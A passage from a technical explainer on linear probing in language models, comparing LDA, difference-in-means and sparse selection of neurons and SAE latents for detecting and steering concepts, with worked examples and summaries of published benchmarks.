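This treats every neuron as if it had extra independent noise with variance $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$ the formula gives LDA, and as $\lambda$ grows the direction approaches the difference in means. Ridge regression on labels of $+1$ and $-1$ gives the same series of directions. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty also approaches the difference in means as the penalty grows, but it may pass through different directions on the way.

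The table gives the four features' weights, scaled so that $x_1$ has weight 1. Within each class, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated with $x_3$ and $x_4$, so including $x_3$ and $x_4$ in the probe doesn't change the ratio between the weights of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| $\lambda$ | Weight of $x_1$ | Weight of $x_2$ | Weight of $x_3$ and of $x_4$ | Accuracy, $x_1$ and $x_2$ only | Accuracy, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
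| 0 (LDA) | 1 | −0.97 | 0.12 | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | −0.88 | 0.52 | 96% | 95% |
| 9 | 1 | −0.49 | 0.68 | 74% | 82% |
| Very large (difference in means) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 63% | 69% |

Ranking neurons by the size of their weights puts the suppressor second at $\lambda=1$ and last at $\lambda=9$, even though the network and the texts are the same. The suppressor falls below $x_3$ and $x_4$ in the ranking when $\lambda$ passes 3.8.

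The suppressor loses its weight under regularisation because cancelling the noise relies on a combination of neurons that barely varies. LDA splits $\delta$ into components along the principal axes of the noise and divides each component by the variance along its axis. For the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$, the variances along the two axes are 18.1 and 0.12, so without regularisation LDA weights the component along the low-variance axis about 146 times as heavily as the other. Regularisation adds $\lambda$ to both variances, which reduces this factor to 17 at $\lambda=1$ and 3 at $\lambda=9$.

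In practice, people choose the $\lambda$ that gives the best predictions on held-out examples. This value is larger for small data sets, because the small variances are the hardest to estimate. Two analysts with different amounts of data could therefore each fit the best probe they can to the same layer and report different neurons as important.

The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate. In the layers they studied, $\tau$ was about 0.01 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 for Gemma-3-12B. Setting $\lambda=1$ would give a direction close to the difference in means in LLaMA and almost no regularisation in Gemma.

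### Filters and patterns

A large weight in a dense probe may belong to a suppressor. In a 2014 paper on brain imaging, *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*, Haufe and co-authors separated two vectors that people often confuse. The *filter* is the weight vector $w$, which one applies to the activations to extract the concept. The *pattern* $a$ describes how the activations move as the probe's output moves. Gjølbye and colleagues give the conversion, which for a single probe is

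$$a=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w}{\mathrm{Var}(w\cdot x)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}(x)$ is the covariance of the activations over all examples, positive and negative together. Each entry of $a$ is the slope from regressing one neuron's activation on the probe's output.

For the pair, the overall covariance has variances of 10 and 9.25 and a covariance of 9. Multiplying it by the LDA weights gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}10&9\\9&9.25\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}8.22\\-8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}10.22\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

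The suppressor has almost as large a weight as $x_1$ in the filter and no place in the pattern. Sadeghi and Becker show that this holds for LDA in general. If $\pi$ is the share of positive examples, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta=\big(1+\pi(1-\pi)D^2\big)\,\delta$$

so the pattern of the LDA probe is the mean difference, up to scale. The two ways of weighing neurons are then the filter and the pattern of one and the same probe.

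The equation holds only without regularisation. The pattern's entry for the suppressor $x_2$ is 0.42 times its entry for $x_1$ at $\lambda=1$, and 0.80 times at $\lambda=9$. For the difference-in-means probe, whose filter ignores $x_2$, it is 0.90 times. The pattern is correct in each case, because these probes fail to cancel the legal prose, so their output and $x_2$ both rise and fall with it. Computing the mean differences directly is a better way to find which neurons differ between French and other texts, since the pattern of a poorly fitted or heavily regularised probe can differ from them.

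Each vector answers its own question:

- The filter $w$ gives the change in the probe's output when one neuron's activation rises by one unit and the others stay fixed.
- The pattern $a$ gives the neurons that vary along with the probe's output.
- The mean difference $\delta$ gives the neurons whose average activation differs when the concept is present.

In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues draw a related distinction between a feature's influence on a model's decision and its statistical relation to the target. They argue that people often mistake the first for the second. The weight on age in the blood-pressure example is easy to misread in this way.

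Tests that disable a neuron have the same problem. One common test sets a neuron's weight to zero and records how much worse the probe predicts. Another shuffles the neuron's values among the examples. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods*, Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for both tests on a two-feature problem and find that both assign importance to the suppressor whenever its noise correlates with the other feature's noise. In the French example, removing $x_2$ from the best probe lowers accuracy from 98 to 63 per cent, and shuffling it lowers accuracy to 59 per cent. We can conclude from these losses that the probe needs $x_2$, but not that $x_2$ responds to French.

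### Detection on familiar and unfamiliar data

In theory, LDA detects a concept at least as well as difference in means, as long as the covariance is known and stays the same. But covariance estimates are noisy, and the covariance can change from one kind of text to another.

Sadeghi and Becker compared the two ends of the family, and the directions between them, on fixed data and a fixed layer. They used three instruction-tuned models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B) and took the residual-stream vector at the last token of each text, a little less than halfway through the network. The two concepts were truthfulness, with 5,882 true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and positive sentiment, with 2,000 Yelp reviews. They estimated $\delta$ and $\Sigma$ on about half of the examples and computed $w_\lambda$ for 13 values of $\lambda$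 from $0.001\tau$ to $1{,}000\tau$. They then measured the AUC of these directions and of the pure difference in means on the remaining examples.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near $\lambda=\tau$, with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Taking the covariance into account clearly improved detection, even though there were fewer examples than dimensions and the estimate of $\Sigma$ had no inverse. The best $\lambda$ was far from zero, whereas in the invented pair, $\lambda=9$, which is close to $\tau$, lowers accuracy by 24 points. The true covariance is known in that example, so regularisation can only do harm. The study covers directions computed from the formula for $w_\lambda$, and Sadeghi and Becker note that a trained logistic probe may behave differently.

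A larger benchmark, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), found no such gap. It tested detection of 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training texts per concept. It scored each text by its highest-scoring token and computed AUC. Difference in means was among the best methods, and Sadeghi and Becker describe it as tied with trained linear probes in detection.

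Several differences between the two studies could explain this. With 144 texts, Wu and colleagues had much less data for estimating how thousands of coordinates vary together, and rules that ignore correlations tend to do better when data are scarce. Their probe also treated every token of a positive text as a positive example, including tokens unrelated to the concept. The classes may also have been easier to tell apart, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training texts and the Gemma model under study wrote the negative ones, often in response to unrelated instructions. A direction could therefore separate them partly by authorship. The test set reduces this problem by including harder negatives, which use a word from the concept in another sense. On the evidence of both studies, difference in means is a strong detector when labelled data are scarce, but it may not stay competitive when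 there are thousands of examples.

Marks and Tegmark tested how well probes transfer between kinds of text. They trained probes on simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in, and tested them on others, such as the meanings of Spanish words. Their *mass-mean probe* has two versions. The first uses $\delta$ alone, and the second uses $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which makes it LDA. They used the second version only when the test statements came from the same data set as the training statements, so the transfer results are for the plain difference in means.

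Difference in means transferred worse than logistic regression in the smallest model, LLaMA-2-7B, but about equally well in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. In both larger models, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers together classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish statements correctly, whatever the method. Marks and Tegmark didn't test both versions of the mass-mean probe on the same unfamiliar data, so we don't know how much the correction would have hurt there.

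The example with $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives one reason to expect that it could. Suppose that in a new collection of texts both neurons are as noisy as before, but their noise is independent. The LDA weights then subtract noise that isn't in $x_1$, which adds to the total noise, and accuracy drops from 98 to 59 per cent. Difference in means stays at 63 per cent because its weights don't rely on the correlation. If the two neurons still share their noise in the new texts, however, LDA keeps its full advantage. One can check whether the correlations carry over by estimating the within-class covariance on both collections.

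### Steering

Researchers also use directions to change a model's behavior by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. A direction that is good for detection isn't necessarily good for steering. For example, adding the LDA direction to the invented pair raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$, a combination that French text doesn't produce on average.

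Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to the activations of LLaMA-2 models as they judged Spanish translations true or false. They scored the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. With directions learned from statements about cities, shifting the 13-billion-parameter model from "false" toward "true" scored 0.77 for difference in means and 0.13 for logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.55. Difference in means had the larger effect in 14 of 16 cases, which covered four training sets of true and false statements, both models, and shifts toward both "true" and "false".

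Some of that advantage comes from how they scaled the push. They made each direction just long enough that adding it would raise the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. For a direction at an angle $\varphi$ to $\delta$, this length is $\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\varphi$, so the push along the logistic direction was always shorter than the push along the difference in means.

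A successful push may not show that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also took the difference in means between texts with likely final words and texts with unlikely ones. These texts were not statements of fact, yet in the 13-billion-parameter model this direction scored 0.70 for turning false into true, almost as much as the direction from the city statements. Likelihood and truth were strongly correlated among the Spanish statements ($r=0.95$), so the model may have been responding to either.

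Nora Belrose gave a theoretical argument for steering with the difference in means on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group. Suppose that the rest of the network reads the concept with some linear function $\beta\cdot x+\alpha$ that we don't know. The network's concept might even differ somewhat from ours. The argument assumes only that this function predicts our labels better than a constant would. It then goes as follows:

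1. Every such $\beta$ satisfies $\beta\cdot\delta>0$. Otherwise the function would on average be no higher on positive examples than on negative ones, and for the usual convex losses a constant would do at least as well.
2. Conversely, every $\beta$ with $\beta\cdot\delta>0$ beats a constant after suitable rescaling and shifting. The assumption therefore rules out nothing else.
3. Adding a vector $u$ to the activations changes the function by $\beta\cdot u$. If $u$ points in any direction other than $\delta$, some permitted $\beta$ makes this change negative, so the push has the opposite of the intended effect. Only $u$ in the direction of $\delta$ is safe for every permitted $\beta$.

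The worst case covers many readings that training seems unlikely to produce. For example, the LDA direction would push a network the wrong way if the network read French from $x_1+1.1x_2$, but that reading is right only 56 per cent of the time, and it is hard to see why training would produce it when $x_1-x_2$ is available. The guarantee also covers only the sign of the effect, and the effect may be tiny. If $\beta$ is known, the most effective push of a given length is along $\beta$ itself, as Belrose points out. So if a network did read the concept the way the best probe does, LDA would steer it better than difference in means.

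Sadeghi and Becker tested this on real models. To correct for the size of the push, they compared all directions at steering strengths that produced the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences. For truthfulness, they recorded how much steering widened the margin between the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, they recorded the shift in the odds of positive over negative words. In all six combinations of model and concept, the strongest steering directions lay between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, closer to the difference in means than the best detectors were. When they varied the layer, the same order held in 59 of 60 combinations.

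For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of the difference in means. Most of this gap can be explained by a simple calculation which assumes that the model responds only to the part of a push along $\delta$. The effect is then proportional to the cosine between the push and $\delta$, which was 0.25 to 0.46 at the detection end of the family. Those directions disturbed unrelated text less, so they could be longer for the same side effect, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, which wasn't enough to compensate. The calculation predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations. This suggests that the later layers respond to truthfulness roughly along the mean difference, without the noise cancelling of the best probe.

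Sentiment looked like an exception when Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions on full reviews but steered on short prompts built from the reviews' opening words. The best detector steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two had 27 to 56 per cent more effect. When they estimated the directions on the prompts themselves, the effect of the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ fell to between 22 and 54 per cent of that of the difference in means. The advantage of the intermediate direction vanished in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31 per cent in Qwen.

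They also carried directions from one model to another through linear maps fitted on neutral text. A steering direction is a displacement of the activations, so it must be multiplied by the map from the first model to the second. A probe scores activations, so the second model's activations must first be mapped back to the first model's, which is equivalent to multiplying the probe's weights by the transpose of the reverse map. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the AUC above chance that the second model's own probe achieved. The transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 cases this was a smaller share than the probe kept. The 12 cases come from only three models and two concepts, and an AUC near its ceiling makes losses look small. On a scale without that ceiling, the probe kept the larger share in 9 of the 12.

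## What have comparisons on neurons found?

On the four invented features, joint selection raised accuracy from 76 to 98 per cent. The measured gains on real neurons have been far smaller. Gurnee and colleagues compared selection methods on seven language models. With eight neurons, the best joint method beat ranking by mean difference by 1.6 points of F1, but with one neuron it did 1.4 points worse. Earlier studies, from 2018 onwards, had mostly tested each ranking with the classifier that produced it, which makes it hard to tell whether a good result came from the ranking or the classifier. All of these comparisons used models much smaller than today's largest.

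### Probe weights and greedy selection

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, studied neurons in two recurrent networks, a translation model and a language model. A neuron here is one coordinate of a network's hidden state. For tasks such as labelling each word's part of speech, they trained a logistic probe on all the neurons with an elastic-net penalty, then ranked the neurons by the absolute size of their probe weights.

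The chosen penalty was weak, lowering the probe's accuracy on English parts of speech only from 94.0 to 93.4 per cent. Making the L1 part a hundred times stronger reduced accuracy to 82.8 per cent. The ranking therefore comes from a nearly unrestricted dense probe, in which suppressors can have large weights.

To test the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues kept only the top or only the bottom few per cent of the coordinates, set the rest to zero, and measured how well the trained probe still predicted. They also retrained the probe on the kept coordinates. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) reports that in these tests the information was spread over many coordinates but concentrated towards the top of the ranking. It was more spread out for verbs and place names than for small closed categories such as determiners. But doing better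 than its own reverse is a weak test of a ranking, and later work showed that ranking by mean difference passes it too.

A probe can also score highly on these tasks by recognising individual words, without using much grammar. Giving every English word its most frequent part of speech is right 91.6 per cent of the time, compared with 93.5 per cent for the probe on the translation model.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied their greedy Gaussian method to BERT to study grammatical properties in 36 languages. On average, 35 of the 768 coordinates held a reasonable amount of the information, and adding more brought diminishing returns. Two coordinates were enough to largely separate the English present and past tenses. The researchers preferred mutual information to accuracy as a measure because accuracy can make a probe look better than it is. In Latin, their probe was right slightly more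 than 65 per cent of the time, but always guessing the most common value does equally well.

So a few dozen coordinates can be enough. This doesn't show that joint selection is necessary, because ranking coordinates individually might find an equally good set of the same size.

### Separating the ranking from the classifier

Antverg and Belinkov addressed this by testing every ranking with more than one classifier. They used two multilingual transformers, M-BERT and XLM-R, and took 768 hidden-state coordinates from each of three layers. With nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes (not every language has every attribute), this gave 156 settings per model. They compared three rankings:

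- by the average absolute weight in a linear probe, a modified version of the 2018 method;
- by greedy selection with the Gaussian probe;
- by mean difference, summed over all pairs of values when an attribute has more than two.

They also reversed each ranking and added a random one, then tested all seven rankings with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier on up to 150 coordinates.

In almost half of the settings, each proper ranking beat the random one and the random one beat the reversed ones, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of coordinates. In some of these, the Gaussian classifier did better on random or even reversed coordinates than the linear classifier did on the top coordinates from its own ranking. In others, the Gaussian classifier fitted the data so badly that the linear one beat it even when using random or reversed coordinates.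 If each ranking had been tested only with its own classifier, the Gaussian ranking would have looked excellent in the settings where its classifier did well and useless in those where it fitted badly.

The Gaussian classifier did well partly by memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov gave each word a random label and trained the classifiers to predict it, which is possible only by memorising words. A classifier's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this one. Beyond a certain number of coordinates, the linear classifier was more selective than the Gaussian one in every setting. Memorising helps most with parts of speech, where function words such as pronouns recur often.

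With the classifier held fixed, the greedy Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of coordinates. Even the linear classifier did better with that ranking than with the one from its own weights. For larger sets the order reversed, and at 150 coordinates the linear classifier with its own ranking was significantly better than any other pairing of a classifier with a proper ranking. Ranking by mean difference gave decent results but usually came third.

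Antverg and Belinkov attribute the decline of greedy selection on larger sets to its greediness and its Gaussian assumption. Ranking by weight may do badly on small sets because the weights come from a probe that uses all 768 coordinates. A coordinate that only cancels noise in the 200th-ranked coordinate is useless in a set of ten, which excludes the 200th.

The mean difference had one clear strength, its consistency across languages. In layer 7 of M-BERT, Spanish and French shared 70 of their 100 top-ranked coordinates for grammatical number, compared with 13 expected by chance. The greedy rankings rarely agreed across languages. This could be a side effect of avoiding redundancy, since a method that selects only one of several near copies may pick a different copy each time.

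### Changing the selected coordinates

A set of coordinates can predict an attribute well even if the model makes no use of them. Antverg and Belinkov therefore changed the selected coordinates and observed which word the model then predicted. To switch an attribute from value $z$ to value $z'$, such as from present to past tense, they shifted each of the top $k$ coordinates by

$$h_j \;\leftarrow\; h_j+\alpha_j\big(\bar h_j(z')-\bar h_j(z)\big)$$

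where $\bar h_j(z)$ is the average of coordinate $j$ over words with value $z$. The multiplier $\alpha_j$ was 8 for the top-ranked coordinate and fell to 0 for the last. A change counted as a success if the predicted word kept its dictionary form and changed only in the intended attribute. For tense, turning "makes" into "made" was a success, but turning it into "make" or "prepared" was not.

They ran this test in English, Spanish and French and compared success rates at the point where shifting more coordinates stopped helping. In M-BERT, the mean-difference ranking had the highest rate in 19 of 24 combinations of language, attribute and layer, and it usually needed fewer coordinates. For Spanish number in the last layer, it changed 40 per cent of the words correctly with 80 coordinates, compared with 23 per cent for probe weights with 150 and 16 per cent for greedy selection with 140. The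 advantage was smaller in XLM-R, where the mean difference had the highest rate in 11 cases and probe weights in eight, with five ties. Greedy selection never had the highest rate in either model.

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the mean difference tends to find the neurons that the model uses. But their test favours it by construction, because the shift is proportional to the mean difference. For an attribute with two values, ranking by mean difference therefore gives the largest total shift possible with $k$ coordinates. A suppressor with equal means would not move at all, however much the model relied on it. The other results fit this explanation, because the mean-difference ranking also caused more unintended changes. In layer 2, shifting its top 50 coordinates for Spanish gender altered 49 per cent of the predicted words, and only 37 per cent were successes. A fairer comparison would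 give every ranking the same total shift.

Setting coordinates to zero, the more common test, revealed even less. Zeroing the same 50 changed 1 per cent of the words. In most settings, zeroing about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 did not change the output, and the ranking used to choose them made little difference.

### Do different methods pick the same neurons?

Fan and colleagues compared six ways of ranking hidden-state coordinates in BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Three used the weights of linear probes trained with an L1, ridge or elastic-net penalty. The other three used greedy Gaussian selection, the mean difference, and the overlap between the words that strongly activate a coordinate and the words with the concept.

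They first used the standard test, training an unpenalized linear classifier on the chosen coordinates. The figures are averages over part-of-speech concepts and all layers of BERT.

| Ranking | Accuracy with 30 coordinates | Accuracy with 100 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge weights | 95% | 98% |
| L1 weights | 93% | 96% |
| Mean difference | 92% | 96% |
| Overlap score | 91% | 95% |
| Random | 81% | 92% |

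The two joint rankings do slightly better than the two single-feature ones, but even random coordinates do well once there are a hundred of them. Fan and colleagues distrust this test because a linear classifier may favour coordinates that another linear classifier picked. That is a fair objection if the aim is to find the coordinates that "really" encode a concept, but not if the aim is to find a small set from which a linear probe predicts well, since that is what the test measures.

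As an alternative, Fan and colleagues used a voting scheme that scores each method by the average overlap between the coordinates it selects and those the other methods select. The overlap of two sets is the number of coordinates in both divided by the number in either. In BERT, the mean difference scored 0.27, elastic net 0.26, L1 0.24, ridge 0.18, the overlap score 0.16 and greedy Gaussian selection 0.09, compared with 0.02 for random choice. A second version of the scheme, which also accounts for rank, put the mean difference first in eight of nine combinations of model and layer. Fan and colleagues describe the mean difference as the most consistent method.

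The headline claim that the methods share over 60 per cent of their top neurons holds only for the closest pairs. Mean-difference selection shared up to 66 per cent of its neurons with elastic net and 55 per cent with L1, while ridge shared at most 29 per cent with any other method. The first feature to enter an L1 probe is always the one with the largest mean difference, so some of the agreement between these methods follows from how the penalty works and isn't independent evidence that they found the right neurons.

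Ridge also did well on the accuracy test but badly in the vote. Its coordinates predicted best but got few votes. Fan and colleagues suggest that ridge selects correlated neurons with redundant information, but 30 redundant coordinates should predict worse than 30 varied ones, and ridge's predicted better. Perhaps ridge found combinations that the other methods missed. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a vote penalises any method that finds a good but unusual set, and that several similar methods can outvote the rest. Among the invented features, a method that correctly chose $x_1$ and $x_2$ would be outvoted by the methods that chose $x_3$ and $x_4$.

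### Sparse probes on seven language models

Gurnee and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of single-feature and joint selection. They tested MLP neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The concepts included the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, two-word phrases, and facts about people such as their occupation. For each concept and layer, they used each method to choose up to eight neurons, refitted a logistic regression on them, and measured F1 on held-out examples. The table gives the average F1 over models and concepts, counting only the best layer in each case.

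| Method | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=8$ | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 probe weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
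| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

With one neuron there is nothing to select jointly, and the single-feature scores do as well as optimal probing. L1 does worse because it picks the neuron with the largest weight in a probe with many inputs, which may not be the best predictor on its own. As the number of neurons $k$ grows, the joint methods do better than the single-feature scores. The gain in F1 is small, but five neurons chosen by either joint method do as well as eight chosen by mean difference.

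The three single-feature scores are almost interchangeable. Accounting for each neuron's spread, as the F-statistic does, made no difference on average for these neurons.

At $k=2$, optimal probing gained 0.4 points over the mean difference, whereas in the invented example the best pair gained 22 points of accuracy. Strong suppressors may be rare among real neurons, or the experiment may have been unable to find them, because the methods searched only neurons that had passed the screen by mean difference (1,024 per layer, or 50 for optimal probing). The 1,024-neuron screen was mildest in the smallest model, where it kept half of each layer.

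This screen biases the test against joint selection because it discards suppressors. The joint methods' gains must therefore come from avoiding redundant neurons and finding useful combinations among those with large mean differences. The gap would probably have been wider without the screen, although a search through every neuron would also have had more chances to overfit. Optimal probing was also held back by a one-minute time limit and a strong ridge penalty, so we can't tell from its scores how well the best possible set would do. The L1 probe, which chose from twenty times as many neurons, overtook it at $k=6$ and stayed ahead.

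An average over a hundred concepts can also hide large differences between them. A mean gain of 1.6 points could mean that every concept gained 1.6 points, or that one in ten gained 16 and the rest gained nothing. In the second case, anyone interested in a particular concept would have good reason to try joint selection.

Easy negative examples may also shrink the differences between selection methods. If many single neurons can nearly solve the task, no method can improve much on the others. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95 when the other examples were random tokens. In running text, however, fewer than half of its activations were on titles, and most of the rest were on section headings.

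### Concepts with a neuron of their own

An average F1 of 0.83 at $k=1$ means that many concepts have at least one neuron that detects them fairly well. The clearest cases are what Gurnee and colleagues call context neurons, which respond to most tokens in a certain kind of text, such as French or the programming language Go. One responds to the word "return" only when the surrounding code is written in Go. The researchers found these neurons by averaging activations over whole passages, then checked individual tokens to rule out narrower neurons, such as one that responds only to French nouns.

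Gurnee and colleagues also disabled single context neurons by holding them at zero, then measured how well the model predicted text. In the 70-million-parameter model, disabling one French neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8 per cent on average and barely affected other texts. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 43 times as many neurons, disabling one raised it by only 0.2 per cent. Disabling neurons that detect facts about people, such as gender or occupation, had almost no effect, and the model could still state those facts when prompted. The researchers suggest that an earlier layer may have already computed the fact, so that the neuron only responds to it, or that other neurons may do the same job.

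This redundancy would help explain why simple rankings do so well. If dozens of neurons detect a concept, ranking them by nearly any score will find a good one. In early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model, each of the 50 best neurons for a two-word phrase had a high F1 score on its own. A joint method looks for the smallest set that predicts well, so it will leave out most of the redundant neurons. Someone who wants every neuron involved in a concept has to remove the selected ones and search again.

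### Three neurons for "social security"

The two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", had meanings that differed from those of their parts. For each of 21 phrases, Gurnee and colleagues collected 2,000 short passages that ended with the phrase and 8,000 whose last two words matched the phrase in only the first or only the second word. Many neurons separated the two kinds of passage almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than to the original phrase.

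Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that respond to the phrase "social security", but mostly not to either word in other contexts. No single one of these neurons detects the phrase reliably, but the sum of their activations separates it almost perfectly from the rest of the text in the study.

A hypothetical example shows why the sum works. Suppose each of the three neurons outputs 2 for "social security" and up to 3 for certain other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. No threshold on a single neuron then picks out "social security". The sum is 6 for that phrase and at most 3 for any other, so a threshold of 4.5 makes no mistakes. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two unrelated phrases can't together push the sum above the threshold.

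Gurnee and colleagues believe this is the first example of superposition among neurons found in a real language model. It is weaker as an argument for joint selection. The three neurons' signals add together and none of the neurons cancels noise in another, so each has a sizeable mean difference and a simple ranking can find it. Joint selection could help by choosing three neurons whose other triggers don't overlap, which no single-feature score measures. But this requires examples of the other triggers, and the 10,000 passages contained only the phrase and its near misses. A joint method trained on them would have had little evidence about whether "prime factors" activates one of the three neurons or all of them.

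### A concept spread over a thousand neurons

At the other extreme, sparse probes did poorly at detecting falsehood. Gurnee and colleagues used true and false completions of factual sentences, hoping to find a neuron for falsehood. Performance kept improving as they added neurons, up to about 1,024, where accuracy in the best layer reached 90 per cent. They think the probe detects a general pattern of confusion when a sentence ends unexpectedly, not truth or falsehood as such.

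In the Gaussian model, many weak signals would produce this result. If 1,024 neurons carried equal and independent shares of the evidence and reached 90 per cent accuracy together, each would be right 51.6 per cent of the time alone, and any eight would reach only about 55 per cent. No selection method could then find a good small set, because none would exist. A similar curve would also appear if a few neurons were good detectors but cancelling their noise took hundreds of others. The improvement may have stopped at 1,024 neurons only because no more had passed the screen by mean difference.

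### Composition or superposition

Gurnee and colleagues point out that either superposition or *composition* could explain why one neuron detects a concept badly and three together detect it well. In composition, each neuron has a single clear meaning, and the concept is a combination of those meanings.

A concept may be a union of narrower concepts. Suppose a layer has a separate neuron for athletes in each of five sports, but none for athletes in general. If the sports are equally common, a probe on one neuron detects a fifth of all athletes with no false positives, for an F1 of 0.33. A probe on three neurons reaches 0.75, and a probe on all five reaches 1. These are type B neurons, which each detect part of a concept, and none of them is polysemantic.

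A concept may also be an intersection, such as "living female soccer player". Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for whether a person is alive, for gender and for particular sports. Suppose each of the three properties holds for half of the people in a data set, independently of the others. One in eight people then has all three. A probe that predicts a positive whenever the "alive" neuron is on finds every target, but only a quarter of its positive predictions are right, so its F1 is 0.4. F1 rises to 0.67 with two neurons and 1 with three. This rise from $k=1$ to $k=3$ looks just like the rise for "social security", although each neuron has one meaning and nothing is in superposition.

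Checking which neurons are active together can identify a union, since each athlete activates only one of the sport neurons. This check doesn't distinguish an intersection from superposition, because in both cases all three neurons are active on every positive example. Distinguishing them requires examining each neuron on a broad range of text. A neuron for "female" also responds to women who don't play soccer, whereas the "social security" neurons respond to phrases unrelated to each other. Even then, the interpretation can change. The sport neurons turned out to respond to words about their sport in general, not just to athletes' names, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

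On average across concepts, probes of larger Pythia models needed fewer neurons to reach a given F1, but for some concepts they needed more. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model can have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters would then need several neurons instead of one, even though each one is more specific.

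## What have comparisons on SAE latents found?

On neurons, joint selection scored a point or two of F1 higher than ranking by mean difference. No published test seems to have compared the two methods on latents by choosing the same number with each, without a screen, and comparing the resulting probes. Researchers have almost always ranked latents by mean difference and then compared the probe with a dense probe on the original activations. The dense probe has usually performed better. These experiments also show that many concepts are spread over several latents, and the selection method could matter for those concepts.

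### Why one latent was supposed to be enough

Researchers train SAEs to reconstruct each activation vector from a few latents, hoping that each latent will represent one concept. If one latent represented French and nothing else, almost any score would rank that latent first, and selecting latents jointly rather than singly would make little difference.

Latents should also contain less noise for a second feature to cancel. Much of the noise in a neuron is interference from other concepts. Suppose the direction for legal prose overlaps with the direction for French by 0.1, and an English contract activates the legal direction with strength 3. A plain weighted sum for French then gives 0.3 on the contract. A latent with an intercept of −0.5 outputs zero, because 0.3 − 0.5 is negative and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A probe on latents would then have no interference to subtract, so it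 would not need a suppressor.

If latents also fire independently within each class, their within-class correlations are zero. In the Gaussian model, ranking by the standardised mean difference then gives the best set of each size. Latents are far from Gaussian, and a ranking can fail even for independent features, as it did for the type A and type B neurons. But the large failures, like the one with $x_1$ and $x_2$, would not occur.

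### The standard recipe

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned this expectation into a benchmark. They trained over 200 SAEs and ran eight evaluations on them, including k-sparse probing. Like *AbsTopK*, this evaluation ranks the latents by mean difference, trains a linear probe on the top $k$ and measures how well the probe does.

They use $k$ of 1, 2 and 5 but focus on 1, because a concept that maps to one latent is the easiest for a person to interpret. This recipe was still SAEBench's default when *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the benchmark. As described, it ranks latents by the raw difference, so it can favour a latent that activates rarely but strongly over a more useful one.

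All the SAEs did much better than raw residual-stream coordinates, which reached 65 per cent accuracy at layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Those coordinates are a weak baseline because they are not a privileged basis. The SAEs' scores fell within a narrow range, so they did little to distinguish one design from another.

Chanin ran the test five times with different random seeds on one SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on the same layer. He also ran a newer variant that uses 113 data sets instead of five, fits its probes with an L1 penalty, and chooses the penalty's strength by cross-validation.

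| Test | Accuracy, $k=1$ | Accuracy, $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Default, 5 data sets | 72.2% | 85.2% |
| Variant, 113 data sets | 76.3% | 80.0% |

Four more latents add 13 points on the five default data sets, which cover attributes such as language and profession, but fewer than 4 points on the broader collection. How close a concept comes to having its own latent therefore depends heavily on which concepts one tests.

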